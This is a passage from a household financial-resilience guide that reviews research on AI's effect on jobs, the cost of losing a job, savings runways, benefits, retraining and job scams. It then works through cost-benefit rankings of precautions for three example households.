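The three studies measure different things, so they don't flatly contradict one another. US tariffs and sharp changes in immigration also make any effect of AI in Canada hard to isolate. But the Canadian result is a good reason not to blame AI for every graduate who can't find work. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) describes another study, which found no evidence that young workers were particularly harmed in the European country where people use generative AI most at work.

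Rising interest rates, rather than AI, may explain the American figures. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs*, a review by Stanford economists, cites evidence from two papers that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after US interest rates rose in 2022 but before ChatGPT's release. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls for interest rates and other factors to an earlier version of their work, the decline among young workers became noticeable only in 2024. That timing fits AI better, because models could do much less in 2022. The gap has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Still, Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data.

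Layoffs that companies attribute to AI are also weak evidence that AI is eliminating jobs. According to SIEPR, some firms may be correcting pandemic over-hiring or freeing up cash to spend on AI. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of American jobs most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) calls the net effect on jobs uncertain.

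AI is probably part of the reason young people have trouble getting office jobs, but there is little sign so far that it has put many established office workers out of work. The data end between March and August 2026, though, and AI has improved since. A household with a 23-year-old looking for a first job in software or customer service has more reason to plan for AI than one with a 45-year-old already working in the same field, although the 45-year-old has more to lose.

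### What an established job is worth

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) followed Pennsylvania workers who left distressed firms after at least six years with the same employer, and compared their earnings with those of similar workers who kept their jobs. Long-term losses averaged 25% of annual earnings, and there was little sign that the gap would close even five years or more after the workers left. Their earnings had begun to slip about three years before the job ended, as overtime and pay rises dwindled.

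Pennsylvania in the early 1980s was an unusually bad place to lose a job because its steel industry was collapsing. Losses were smaller in Connecticut in the 1990s and early 2000s. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* (Couch and Placzek, 2010) found that displaced workers there lost just over 30% of their earnings at first and 12–15% after six years. At that point, someone who used to earn $50,000 would still be at least $6,000 a year worse off. This is partly because long-serving employees know their firm's systems and customers, so they often earn more than a new employer would pay them.

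Losing a job is much worse in a general downturn. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) estimates how much American men lost over the 20 years after a mass layoff, counting later years for less. Men laid off when national unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings, while those laid off when it was above 8% lost 2.8 years' worth. For a man who earned $50,000 a year, that is $70,000 compared with $140,000. In a recession, more people compete for fewer openings, and many take worse jobs and need years to recover. Their savings, house and partner's job are also at risk.

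People who are just starting out also lose earnings, though less. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012), in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession*, found that Canadians who graduated into a typical recession earned about 9% less at first. The gap had halved after five years and disappeared after ten, mostly because they moved to better employers.

### Would losing a job to AI look the same?

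Nobody has yet measured the long-term earnings of people displaced by AI, and there are arguments for expecting both smaller and larger losses.

Losses may be smaller for many exposed workers because they have more to fall back on than a steelworker in a one-industry town. Manning and Aguirre (2026), cited in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, assess how well different workers could adapt, using factors such as their savings, age, transferable skills and local job market. They find that most highly exposed American workers are fairly well placed to adapt, but about six million are not, most of them women in clerical and administrative jobs. If AI mainly reduces hiring, as the American and French studies suggest, much of the adjustment can also happen as people retire or leave by choice.

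Losses from AI could be larger because a change in technology can devalue a whole occupation. A bookkeeper whose firm goes bankrupt can look for the same work elsewhere, but won't find it if every firm has automated it. *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) attributes 45% of the earnings decline after job loss to technological change. Displaced workers moved to lower-paid work when new jobs in their old occupation required skills they lacked. The study covers an earlier wave of computers and software, so the figure may not apply to AI, but the mechanism plausibly does.

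The older estimates are a reasonable starting point for planning. A household in which someone would have to change occupation should assume that the next job will pay less, and should not count on savings to make up the difference until pay returns to normal.

### Working out the runway

The financial runway is the number of months a household can pay for essentials after its income falls:

runway = liquid savings ÷ (essential monthly spending − remaining income)

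Liquid savings means money the household can spend within days or weeks without a penalty, so it excludes pensions and the value of the house. Essentials are housing, food, energy, insurance, medicine, transport, childcare and minimum debt payments. Remaining income is any after-tax income the household still receives, such as benefits or a partner's wage.

Suppose a household has $6,000 saved, spends $2,500 a month on essentials and would receive $1,300 a month in unemployment benefits. It would be short by $1,200 a month, so its savings would last five months. Cutting essentials by $200 a month would reduce the shortfall to $1,000 and make the savings last six months. Without that cut, the household would need another $1,200 in savings to cover the sixth month.

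| What changes | Runway |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 months |
| Essentials fall by $200 from the start | 6 months |
| Essentials fall by $200, but only from the fourth month | 5.4 months |
| A partner earns an extra $600 a month | 10 months |
| Benefits stop after three months | 4 months |
| No benefits at all | 2.4 months |

The partner's $600 doubles the runway because it halves the shortfall. If income covers all the essentials, the household doesn't need its savings for them. The formula assumes that income stays the same, so when benefits have an end date, the household should work out each stage separately.

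This household would need $15,000 to follow the usual advice of saving six months of expenses, but only $7,200 to cover six months of its shortfall. The smaller target is more realistic, but it depends on receiving benefits, so freelancers and others who might not qualify should use the larger one. The calculation takes about 20 minutes with a bank statement and is best done while everyone still has a job.

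### Do small savings prevent hardship?

*Thriving Residents, Thriving Cities* (McKernan, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2016), a study by the American research organisation the Urban Institute, looked at families whose income had been disrupted, for example by a job loss. It found that families with as little as $250 to $749 in savings were less likely to be evicted, miss a housing or utility payment or claim public benefits than families with less than $250. Low-income families with savings coped better than middle-income families without any.

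This is encouraging for people who will never have six months' expenses in the bank, but savers may also have steadier hours, better health, relatives who can lend them money or a habit of paying bills on time. Any of these could explain why they miss fewer payments. In an invented example, 10% of organised families and 30% of disorganised ones miss a payment after a job loss, however much they have saved. If 80% of savers are organised but only 40% of non-savers are, 14% of savers will miss a payment, compared with 22% of non-savers, even though savings have no effect.

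The Urban Institute's researchers adjusted for some differences between families, but survey data can't account for all of them. A trial would have to give a buffer to randomly chosen families and wait for them to lose income. The direct effect of a small buffer is clearer, since a family with $500 can pay a $150 electricity bill or repair the car it needs for interviews. It is much less clear whether the $500 is the reason a family wasn't evicted.

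Sabat and Gallagher (2019), in *Rules of Thumb in Household Savings Decisions*, estimated that more savings made less difference to low-income American households beyond $2,467, or about a month's income. That figure has the same weakness, but it suggests a sensible order for saving: $250 first, then a month's income, then enough to cover the shortfall for as many months as the household can manage.

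A notice account suits most of this money, because a household rarely needs all of it in the first month and the notice period makes it harder for a scammer to reach. The cash set aside for an outage doesn't count towards the runway. For a household with expensive card debt, it makes sense to build a small buffer first, then pay down the card, and then save more, because $1,000 owed at 22% costs $220 a year in interest. An unused credit limit is a poor substitute for savings, since the lender can cut it in a downturn.

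### Unemployment benefits and the day they stop

*Consumer Spending during Unemployment* (Ganong and Noel, 2019) used bank records to follow Americans who received unemployment benefits. Spending on everyday goods and services fell by about 6% when the benefits began and then by less than 1% a month. When the benefits ran out, it fell by another 12% within a month.

The first fall was small because benefits replaced much of the lost pay. The second is more surprising because people usually know months in advance when their benefits will end. A household that planned for the date would cut back gradually and keep some savings for afterwards. Most people in the data didn't, and Ganong and Noel think the best explanation is that people focus too much on the present or expect to find work sooner than they do. The records cover only people who received benefits into an account at one large bank,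 and people without accounts or benefits probably fared worse.

Households can avoid some of that second fall by marking the date benefits end on a calendar on the first day and cutting back straight away. In most American states benefits last up to 26 weeks, but in some the limit is as low as 12. In the UK, the benefit based on past contributions lasts six months and pays less than £100 a week, though a household with few savings may qualify for more.

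In 2018 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 77% of unemployed people who had worked in the previous year hadn't applied for unemployment benefits since their last job, and three in five of those thought they weren't eligible. Some were right, for instance because they had resigned, but applying is free and the agency will decide whether they qualify. Anyone whose employer offers a choice between resigning and redundancy should find out how each affects benefits before signing.

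Nobody has tested the steps below as a set, but delay makes most of them less useful.

1. Apply for benefits on the first day the rules allow, since many systems don't pay for weeks before the claim.
2. Ask the employer for the reason for dismissal in writing, along with final pay, unused holiday and any severance pay.
3. Sort out health insurance, where it came with the job. Americans normally have 60 days to choose a new plan. Keeping the employer's plan can cost the full premium plus 2%, which may be the household's biggest new bill.
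4. Recalculate the runway with the real figures, and cut spending that week.
5. Ring the landlord, mortgage lender and energy company before missing a payment, because they can offer more to someone who isn't yet in arrears.

### Fixed costs, a second earner and insurance

Cutting fixed costs before a job loss helps a household more than cutting treats afterwards. A family can stop eating out immediately, but may need months to get out of a lease or sell a car. Someone who expects trouble at work could put off taking on a bigger mortgage or a new car loan, and waiting costs nothing if the trouble never comes. Moving to a cheaper flat is harder to recommend, because living further from employers can make it harder to find a new job.

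Overpaying a mortgage lowers fixed costs only once the loan is fully paid off. Until then, each overpayment turns cash into home equity, which is hard to borrow against without a job. Farrell, Bhagat and Zhao (2019) found in *Trading Equity for Liquidity* that American homeowners with little cash but more equity defaulted considerably more often than those with less equity but more cash. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but it still seems wise to have a few months' expenses in cash before overpaying.

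A partner's wage makes savings last much longer, as the table shows, but only if the partner already has a job or can find one. *Worker Displacement and the Added Worker Effect* (Stephens, 2002) estimated that American wives' extra work replaced more than a quarter of their displaced husbands' lost income. *Job Displacement, Family Dynamics, and Spousal Labor Supply* (Halla, Schmieder and Weber, 2020), which used Austrian records, found that wives replaced only a tiny fraction. Wives who already work full time can't add many hours, and in a recession they face the same shortage of jobs. Couples who work for the same employer, or in the same exposed occupation, should plan for losing both incomes at once.

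Private insurance against redundancy is rare in the US. *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance* (Hendren, 2017) explains that people often have some idea that their job is at risk, so those most likely to claim are the most eager to buy. Insurers would therefore have to charge so much that everyone else would stay away. UK insurers do sell such policies, but one type, payment protection insurance, became a scandal because banks had sold it to many people who could never have claimed on it. Firms eventually paid back more than £38 billion.

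Households should judge a job-loss insurance policy by what it excludes. Most policies don't cover people who knew redundancies were coming, took voluntary redundancy or lost work soon after the policy began. Suppose a policy costs $40 a month and pays $1,000 a month after a two-month wait. If the buyer has a 3% chance of losing the job in a year, and would then draw three payments on average, the policy costs $480 a year for an expected return of $90. At that price, most people would do better to save the $40 a month, even though it is reasonable to pay extra for protection against ruin.

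### Help with finding work

Job-search help costs little and is supported by better evidence than most retraining. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017) evaluated the main American employment programmes of the time in a trial with more than 30,000 people in 28 areas. One group could use only self-service tools, such as job listings, a second could also get one-to-one help from staff, and a third could get both, plus money for training. Over the following 30 months, people with access to staff help earned more than those with only the self-service tools. The offer of training money did not raise earnings further in that time.

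Liu, Huang and Wang (2014), in *Effectiveness of Job Search Interventions*, pooled 47 evaluations of job search programmes and found that participants had 2.67 times the odds of finding work. If 30% of people would have found a job without help, about 53% would find one with it. The real effect is probably smaller, because some of the studies were not randomised and small studies with disappointing results may never have been published. The most successful programmes taught both practical skills, such as how to present oneself, and ways of staying motivated after rejections.

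Helping some people find work can also make it harder for others. Crépon and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, varied the share of young French job seekers who received intensive help from area to area. Those who got help were more likely to find a stable job within eight months, but the advantage faded and came partly at the expense of job seekers who hadn't received help. This displacement matters a good deal to a government, but less to a person who needs a job soon.

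Acquaintances can be more useful than close friends in a job search, because close friends tend to hear about the same openings as the job seeker. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (Rajkumar et al., 2022) analysed experiments in which LinkedIn varied the contacts it suggested to more than 20 million people. Moderately distant contacts led to the most job moves. Telling former colleagues about a job search early is worthwhile, though many people put it off out of embarrassment.

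### Which retraining pays?

The trial by Fortson and colleagues is a reason not to assume that any course will help, but it doesn't prove that training is useless. Many people who weren't offered the money found courses elsewhere, which narrowed the difference between the groups, and 30 months is a short time in which to recover the earnings lost while studying. *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2005) found that a year of community college raised displaced workers' long-term earnings in Washington State by about 9% for men and 13% for women. Most of the benefit came from technical, mathematical and health courses. People chose their own courses, so this is weaker evidence than a trial.

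Training programmes tied to particular employers and sectors have done better. They ask local employers what they need, select applicants who are likely to finish, train them for specific jobs and help them get hired.

| Programme | Who took part | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Main US programmes (Fortson and colleagues) | Adults and displaced workers | No added earnings from the offer of training money after 30 months |
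| WorkAdvance | About 2,560 low-income adults in New York, Ohio and Oklahoma | Earnings 14% higher in the second year |
| Year Up | About 2,540 people aged 18–24 in eight cities | Earnings 53% higher soon after the programme |

The WorkAdvance result in *Encouraging Evidence on a Sector-Focused Advancement Strategy* (Hendra, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) is an average across four providers with very different results. Per Scholas, which trains computer technicians in the Bronx, produced the largest gains, while another New York provider produced no clear gain. Year Up combines about six months of classes with a six-month internship at a company. Fein and Hamadyk (2018), in *Bridging the Opportunity Divide for Low-Income Youth*, found that participants earned $5,454 in an average quarter, compared with $3,559 in the control group. The gain, which later follow-ups found lasted for years,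 is one of the largest in any trial of job training, but the programme cost about $28,000 per person, and employers paid more than half of that.

Both trials recruited low-paid or young people more than a decade ago, not 50-year-olds who had lost a good salary. Much of the best training was for entry-level office and computer jobs, which are now among the most exposed to AI. The old earnings figures are therefore not a reliable forecast, but the method may well still work if the programmes move to other occupations, because it centres on checking what employers want.

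Before paying for a training course, a job seeker can ask three local employers whether they have hired anyone from it in the past year and would do so again. They can also ask the provider how many people enrolled, finished and got a job in the field, because a percentage alone can mislead. In 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that BloomTech, a coding school, had advertised job placement rates of 71% to 86% when its internal figures were nearer 50%. It is usually better to look for work first and train during the search, unless the old occupation has clearly disappeared.

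### When there is nothing to save

In the US Federal Reserve's 2024 household survey, 63% of adults said they would cover an unexpected $400 expense with cash or its equivalent, and 55% had set aside enough for three months of expenses. Telling the other 45% to save more won't help a parent whose rent takes half her wages.

If such a household has a little to spare in some months, an automatic transfer on payday works better than just planning to save. At $30 a month, the savings would reach $250 in nine months. Some employers will pay part of the wage straight into savings. A tax refund may be the only large sum the household receives all year, and saving even a tenth of it would be a start. In the UK, the government's Help to Save scheme adds a 50% bonus to the savings of some low-paid workers.

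A family with no money to spare can still prepare by checking which benefits it already qualifies for, keeping payslips and contracts where it can find them, and asking a free debt adviser which bills to pay first. Rent, energy and tax usually come before credit cards, even if the card company calls more often, because falling behind on them can lead to more serious harm, such as losing the home or heating or being taken to court. Payday loans reduce how long the family's money will last, because the repayments add to its essential bills.

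Only governments can protect households against most of the long-term loss. A family can save enough to get through five months without wages, but hardly enough to replace 2.8 years of lost earnings. Ganong and Noel calculate that paying unemployment benefits for longer does about four times as much to steady household spending as raising the monthly amount. Governments can also subsidise shorter working hours so that firms keep staff through a temporary slump, though this only delays the layoffs if the jobs aren't coming back.

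Wage insurance helps more directly when a new job pays less. Under a US programme for workers displaced by foreign trade, people aged 50 and over who took a lower-paid job received up to half the difference in pay for two years. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared workers just above and just below the age limit, and found that those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022 and never covered people who lost their jobs to technology. DG Trésor also argues that workers who have to change occupation because of AI will need public support.

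### Job scams

Job seekers are easier to defraud because they expect messages from strangers, send out CVs full of personal details and may be short of money. Americans reported losing $501 million to job and employment-agency scams in 2024, up from $90 million in 2020, according to the FTC.

Much of the growth came from "task scams". The FTC received about 5,000 reports of them in 2023 and about 20,000 in the first half of 2024. Scammers send a text message offering simple online work, such as rating products or "optimising" apps. The victim completes a set of tasks, watches the earnings rise on a screen and may receive a small payment. The next set of tasks requires a deposit, usually in cryptocurrency, and the scammers promise that each further deposit will release the balance. As on a fake investment platform, the balance is fictitious and the first payment is meant to encourage the victim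 to deposit money.

In an older version, a new "employer" sends the recruit a fake cheque for equipment and tells them to forward part of the money to a supplier. When the bank detects the fake, the recruit has to repay the bank. Other fake employers ask for a passport scan and tax number so they can open credit in the recruit's name. Some advertise for "payment agents" to pass money through their own accounts. Recruits who do this are acting as money mules, and may lose their bank accounts and face prosecution.

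An applicant can check a job offer by finding the employer's own website, seeing whether it lists the vacancy, and contacting the personnel department through the details there. Someone waiting to hear about an interview can let unknown callers leave a message, then ring back the same day through the company's switchboard.

Job seekers can avoid most job scams by refusing to pay to get a job, keep it or collect wages. They can also withhold identity documents and bank details until they have confirmed the offer directly with the employer. No one seems to have tested whether teaching job seekers these rules reduces their losses.

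## Deciding what to do first: three households worked through

No household has the time or money for every precaution against fraud, outages, false information and job loss. A rough calculation can show where to start and which uncertain numbers affect that choice.

### What a measure is worth

yearly benefit = chance of the event in a year × loss left after refunds and insurance × share of that loss the measure prevents × share of occasions on which people use it

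The next step is to subtract the yearly cost. For something bought once, that is the price divided by the number of years it will last. Time is also a cost, counted at $20 an hour in the examples below.

The chance of the event is often the hardest number to find, so it helps to work out how high it would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost. Suppose a fraud would cost a household $12,000 after refunds. A measure costs $18 a year, prevents half the loss, and people remember to use it 60% of the time.

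12,000 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3,600

18 ÷ 3,600 = 0.005, or 0.5%

The break-even chance is one in 200 a year, so the household needs to know only whether its risk is higher than that, not the exact figure. If people used the measure only 30% of the time, the break-even chance would rise to one in 100.

The formula needs the average loss, which is easy to confuse with the typical loss. Half of the scams in Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) cost $500 or less, but a few very large losses raised the average to $5,578. It is also easy to count forgetfulness twice. If a trial compares everyone who was offered a measure with everyone who wasn't, its result already includes the people who ignored the measure.

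### Why two measures don't add up

Suppose a transfer limit prevents 50% of losses and a call-back prevents 40%, after allowing for how often people use them. Together they prevent less than 90%, because the call-back can help only with the half that gets past the limit.

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7

The pair prevents 70%, so the call-back adds 20 points instead of 40. Even that figure assumes the two measures are independent, meaning that the call-back works as well on frauds that beat the limit as on any others, which is often too hopeful. A man frightened enough to raise his limit for a scammer probably won't ring back either, and in the worst case the second measure adds nothing. Two measures are more likely to fail independently if they rely on different people, as when one depends on a customer's memory and the other on a bank clerk's questions.

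### How likely are fraud, power cuts and layoffs?

American surveys put the share of adults who experience fraud in a year from about 1% to 33%, partly because they count different things. The Bureau of Justice Statistics found in its crime survey that 1.25% of adults were victims of financial fraud in 2017. Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025) puts the share of adults who reported "experiencing a scam" at 33%. Gallup's figure is probably the most useful for scams, because it is recent and covers people who say a scammer tricked them out of money. Gallup found that 6% of adults had lost money this way in 2025, or 10% counting others in their household.

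How much refunds reduce a loss depends on the payment method. According to the Federal Reserve's *Banking* (2026), 31% of people whose fraud involved a debit card lost money for good, compared with 52% for payment apps and 65% for cryptocurrency. Excluding credit card fraud, US consumers lost $56 billion after refunds in 2025, or about $210 for each of roughly 265 million adults. Households in other countries need local figures. In England and Wales, the Office for National Statistics found that victims who lost money got all of it back in 85% of bank and credit account frauds, but in 48% of consumer frauds.

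Power cuts vary far more by place. The average American customer lost power for nearly six hours a year between 2014 and 2023 and for 11 hours in 2024, according to *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025) from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. The 2024 average was nearly 53 hours in South Carolina but under two in Arizona and Massachusetts. Puerto Rico averaged 36 hours in 2025, not counting hurricanes and other major events, according to the EIA's *Duration of power outages in Puerto Rico not caused by major events*. A household should therefore look up its own state in the EIA's *Reliability Metrics Using Any Method of U.S. Distribution System by State*.

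In 2025, 7% of all adults reported a layoff, up from 6% a year earlier, according to the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026). The rate was 13% among Black adults and 5% among White adults. The 7% figure counts retired people, so the average risk for people with jobs is higher, though a long-serving office worker may face less.

### Effect sizes and guesses

Very few measured effects are good enough to put into the formula. The best is the 18% relative reduction in repeat fraud that Langton and colleagues found in the postal trial. Akesson and colleagues measured an 81% reduction, but in a simulated banking app, and customers can't add a cancel button to their own bank's screen. Most other numbers have to be guesses.

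| Measure | Share of loss prevented | Share of occasions used | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam practice every three months | 18% | Already included | Field trial of repeated mailings; applying it to family practice is an assumption |
| Savings that only a branch can release | 40% | 90% | Assumption |
| Battery for a medical device | 80% | 80% | Assumption |

Because these numbers are weak, each household should halve and double the doubtful ones to see whether its order changes. This range is reasonable even for the 18%, because the trial had a wide margin of error.

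### A retired man with savings

A 76-year-old man lives alone, like one in five Americans aged 60 and over. He has $90,000 in savings and a pension that covers his bills. He has no job to lose, so fraud is probably his largest financial risk among the four shocks.

In the Federal Reserve's survey, 9% of people aged 60 and over had experienced fraud that didn't involve a credit card. About 65% of victims of all ages lost money, and among older victims who lost money, a tenth lost at least $15,000. If the 65% holds for older victims, his chance of a loss that large is 0.09 × 0.65 × 0.10, or about 0.6% a year. If such losses average $40,000 and he gets nothing back, his expected loss is about $240 a year, leaving out smaller frauds.

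| Measure | Yearly loss prevented | Yearly time | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep $80,000 where only a branch can release it | $86 | 90 minutes ($30) | $56 |
| Practise the call-back every three months | $43 | 80 minutes ($27) | $16 |

With both in place, he prevents about 48% of the loss, not 54%. Once the savings are locked, the practice adds only $28, about the value of the time it takes. He should still do it, because talking with his daughter is little burden and a locked account won't stop him from buying gift cards with his pension.

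Halving the chance of fraud to 0.3% or doubling it to 1.2% doesn't change the order, because it scales both benefits equally. The effect sizes matter more. If the locked account prevents only 20% of losses, its net benefit falls to $13 and practice comes first. Practice also comes first if it works twice as well as the trial suggests, with a net benefit of $59 against $56 for the locked account. But the two measures are so close in net benefit, and so cheap, that he might as well do both.

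A monitoring service at $15 a month is easier to judge. It would have to prevent three-quarters of his expected loss to cover its fee, and few products come with evidence that they prevent close to that much.

In his first hour, he rings the bank to lower his transfer limit and book an appointment about the savings (20 minutes), writes his refusal sentence and the bank's number beside the phone (10 minutes), and practises a call-back with his daughter (30 minutes). They also agree that he will never hand cash or gold to a courier. None of this costs money, so he can use the first $100 to prepare for other dangers: perhaps $30 for a battery-powered carbon monoxide alarm, $20 for a torch, $30 for a radio and $20 kept in small notes.

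In the first month he moves the savings and secures his email account. By the third month he has named a trusted contact and found a neighbour to check on him in a heatwave or a long power cut. He repeats the practice every three months and reviews the limits after six months. If he has already paid a scammer once, his daughter should start the practice that week, because the mail-fraud records that Langton and colleagues analysed suggest the 0.6% is probably much too low for him.

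### Two office salaries and little saved

The parents in a family of four each take home $3,300 a month. The family's essentials cost $5,200 a month, and they have $1,800 in savings and owe $3,000 on a credit card at 22%. If one parent loses a job and gets $1,300 a month in benefits, they will be $600 short each month and their savings will last three months. If both parents lose their jobs, the savings will last less than three weeks.

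If each has a 7% chance of a layoff in a year and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses a job is 1 − (0.93 × 0.93), or 13.5%. This is the same formula used for overlapping measures.

They have to decide where to put their next $1,000. Paying down the card is certain to save them $220 a year in interest. Putting the money in a savings account at 3% earns $30 a year, and it also helps if one of them loses a job. We assume that having it then would spare them $1,200 in late fees, emergency borrowing and other costs.

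| Chance of layoff for each partner | Value of $1,000 in savings | Value of $1,000 off the card | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | $113 | $220 | Card |
| 7% | $192 | $220 | Card, narrowly |
| 14% | $342 | $220 | Savings |

Here the uncertain number does affect what the couple should do first. If one of the firms freezes hiring or loses a big client, they should stop making extra payments on the card and build up cash instead. The $1,200 figure is just as uncertain, and doubling it would also put savings first.

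Fraud comes lower on their list. Assuming an average loss of $2,000 after refunds, the household's 10% yearly chance of fraud gives an expected loss of $200 a year. Scam practice would prevent $36 of that and take $27 worth of time. It would still rank below the card and the savings if the average loss were twice as high.

They should spend the first 20 minutes of their hour going through a bank statement to work out how long their money will last and find a fixed cost to cut. Cutting $300 a month would stretch it from three months to six, if their benefits last that long. They can set up an automatic payment for the money they save in another 10 minutes. In the remaining half hour, they can secure the main email account and agree always to ring back before sending money and never to invest on a tip from someone they know only online.

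They could spend about $30 of the first $100 on a carbon monoxide alarm and put the other $70 towards the card. At $300 a month, they should clear the debt and its interest in about 11 months, and they could then put the same amount into savings. During the year they could also freeze the children's credit files, add a few tins to the weekly shop and get back in touch with former colleagues, which is much easier while neither of them needs a job.

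### A renter who depends on a machine

A 58-year-old woman rents a flat in Connecticut and can't safely sleep without a breathing machine. She thinks it uses about 40 watts, so a 500 watt-hour battery would run it for one night. Assuming the battery costs $400 and lasts five years, it would cost $80 a year.

United Illuminating (2026), a Connecticut power company, reports that its average customer had one storm outage every 66 months, lasting 3.4 hours. That is an 18% chance in any year. If an outage of that length starts at a random time, the chance that it overlaps her eight hours of sleep is (8 + 3.4) ÷ 24, or 48%. Her yearly chance of a storm outage while she sleeps is therefore about 9%.

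If one such night in five puts her in hospital and leaves her with $2,000 in bills, her expected loss is $34 a year, and the battery would prevent $22 of it. The battery costs $80 a year, so buying it would leave her $58 a year worse off on average. She would still lose money on it if the chance of an outage were twice as high.

She should get the battery anyway, because the calculation includes her hospital bills but leaves out her risk of dying. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million when it evaluates safety rules. At $13 million, the battery is worth its price if it reduces her yearly risk of dying by more than about one in 220,000. Nobody knows how much it would reduce that risk, but the reduction is probably larger than that for someone who can't safely sleep without the machine.

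The choice depends on how much power the machine uses. If converting the current wastes 15% of the battery's energy and she keeps a fifth of the rest in reserve, she can use about 340 of the 500 watt-hours. At 20 watts that lasts 17 hours, or two nights, and the battery would be the priority. At 80 watts it lasts just over four hours, and finding somewhere else to sleep would be more urgent. A plug-in meter to measure the machine's power use costs about $20, so she should buy that first. She should keep the other $80 as cash in small notes for a taxi to a place with power, which protects her months before she can afford a battery.

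She can do most of the rest by phone in the first hour:

1. Ask the equipment supplier how long she can safely go without the machine, whether it has a battery inside and whether they lend spares (20 minutes).
2. Ask the power company to register her medical need, and find out how it protects registered customers from disconnection for unpaid bills (15 minutes).
3. Arrange a place to sleep and a person who can take her there, with a backup for each (15 minutes).
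4. Write all of this down on paper and give a copy to a neighbour (10 minutes).

The call about unpaid bills is worth making even where storms are rare. Skibell (2026), in *Utility power shutoffs exceed 13 million in 2024*, reports that American utilities cut off customers' power 13.4 million times that year. A disconnection can last much longer than a typical storm outage because the power may stay off until the customer pays.

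She should first ask relatives or a charity to lend her a battery or help pay for one. If nobody will, she could buy one by saving $35 a month for a year, but that is a long time to rely on taxis. Once she has the battery, she should test it, then recharge it every three months. She can leave scam practice until the spring, but she should lock her email account now.

### Where the arithmetic fails

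Averages are a poor guide to rare disasters. Major events such as hurricanes caused 80% of the hours without power in 2024, so most customers had far less than the average of 11 hours and some had days. Ten years without a long outage on one street are little evidence that the next year will be the same. A household can plan for such events more usefully by working out what it would do if the power stayed off for a week, and fixing whatever would become dangerous first.

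The formula can also give a dangerous answer when a loss would be ruinous. Suppose the office couple work for the same firm and would lose their jobs together. The chance that anyone in the family is laid off falls from 13.5% to 7%, so the calculated value of their savings falls too. Yet they are in much more danger, because every layoff would now leave them with less than three weeks of money. Smaller losses can also be serious. In the Federal Reserve's survey, 61% of adults with incomes under $50,000 couldn't cover a $500 expense from savings, but the formula gives a $500 loss the same weight for them as for a man with $90,000.

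Some measures mainly protect other people. Reporting a scam to the authorities may do little for the victim, but it can help investigators find the account that the next victim would have paid into. Only 13% of the scams in Gallup's survey reached the FTC or federal law enforcement. Checking on a neighbour in a heatwave, or waiting to confirm a rumour before forwarding it, would also score close to zero for the household that does it.

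A sensible order is to deal first with anything that could kill someone, then with anything that could make the family lose its home. The formula is for ranking the rest. Favours to other people are worth doing even if they rank low, and most take only a few minutes.

### A yearly check

The check takes an hour, and a fixed date, such as the weekend the clocks change, makes it harder to forget.

1. Update savings, essential spending, income and medical needs, and recalculate the runway (10 minutes).
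2. Look up the power company's latest outage record, and talk about how secure each job is and whether anyone has had a fraud or a near miss (10 minutes). Old figures go out of date: the Office for National Statistics counted 11% more fraud incidents in England and Wales in the year to June 2026 than in the year before.
3. Check that transfer limits, alerts and locked savings are still in place, and that account recovery details are current (10 minutes).
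4. Test the alarm, torches and batteries, and check the dates on water and medicines (10 minutes).
5. Practise one call-back, using a number someone has to look up (10 minutes).
6. Halve and double the shakiest number in the household's ranking. If the order changes, find a better number. Then drop one measure that nobody has used all year, and choose one to add (10 minutes).

A layoff notice, a new medical device, a death in the family or a first fraud is a reason to do the check that week.
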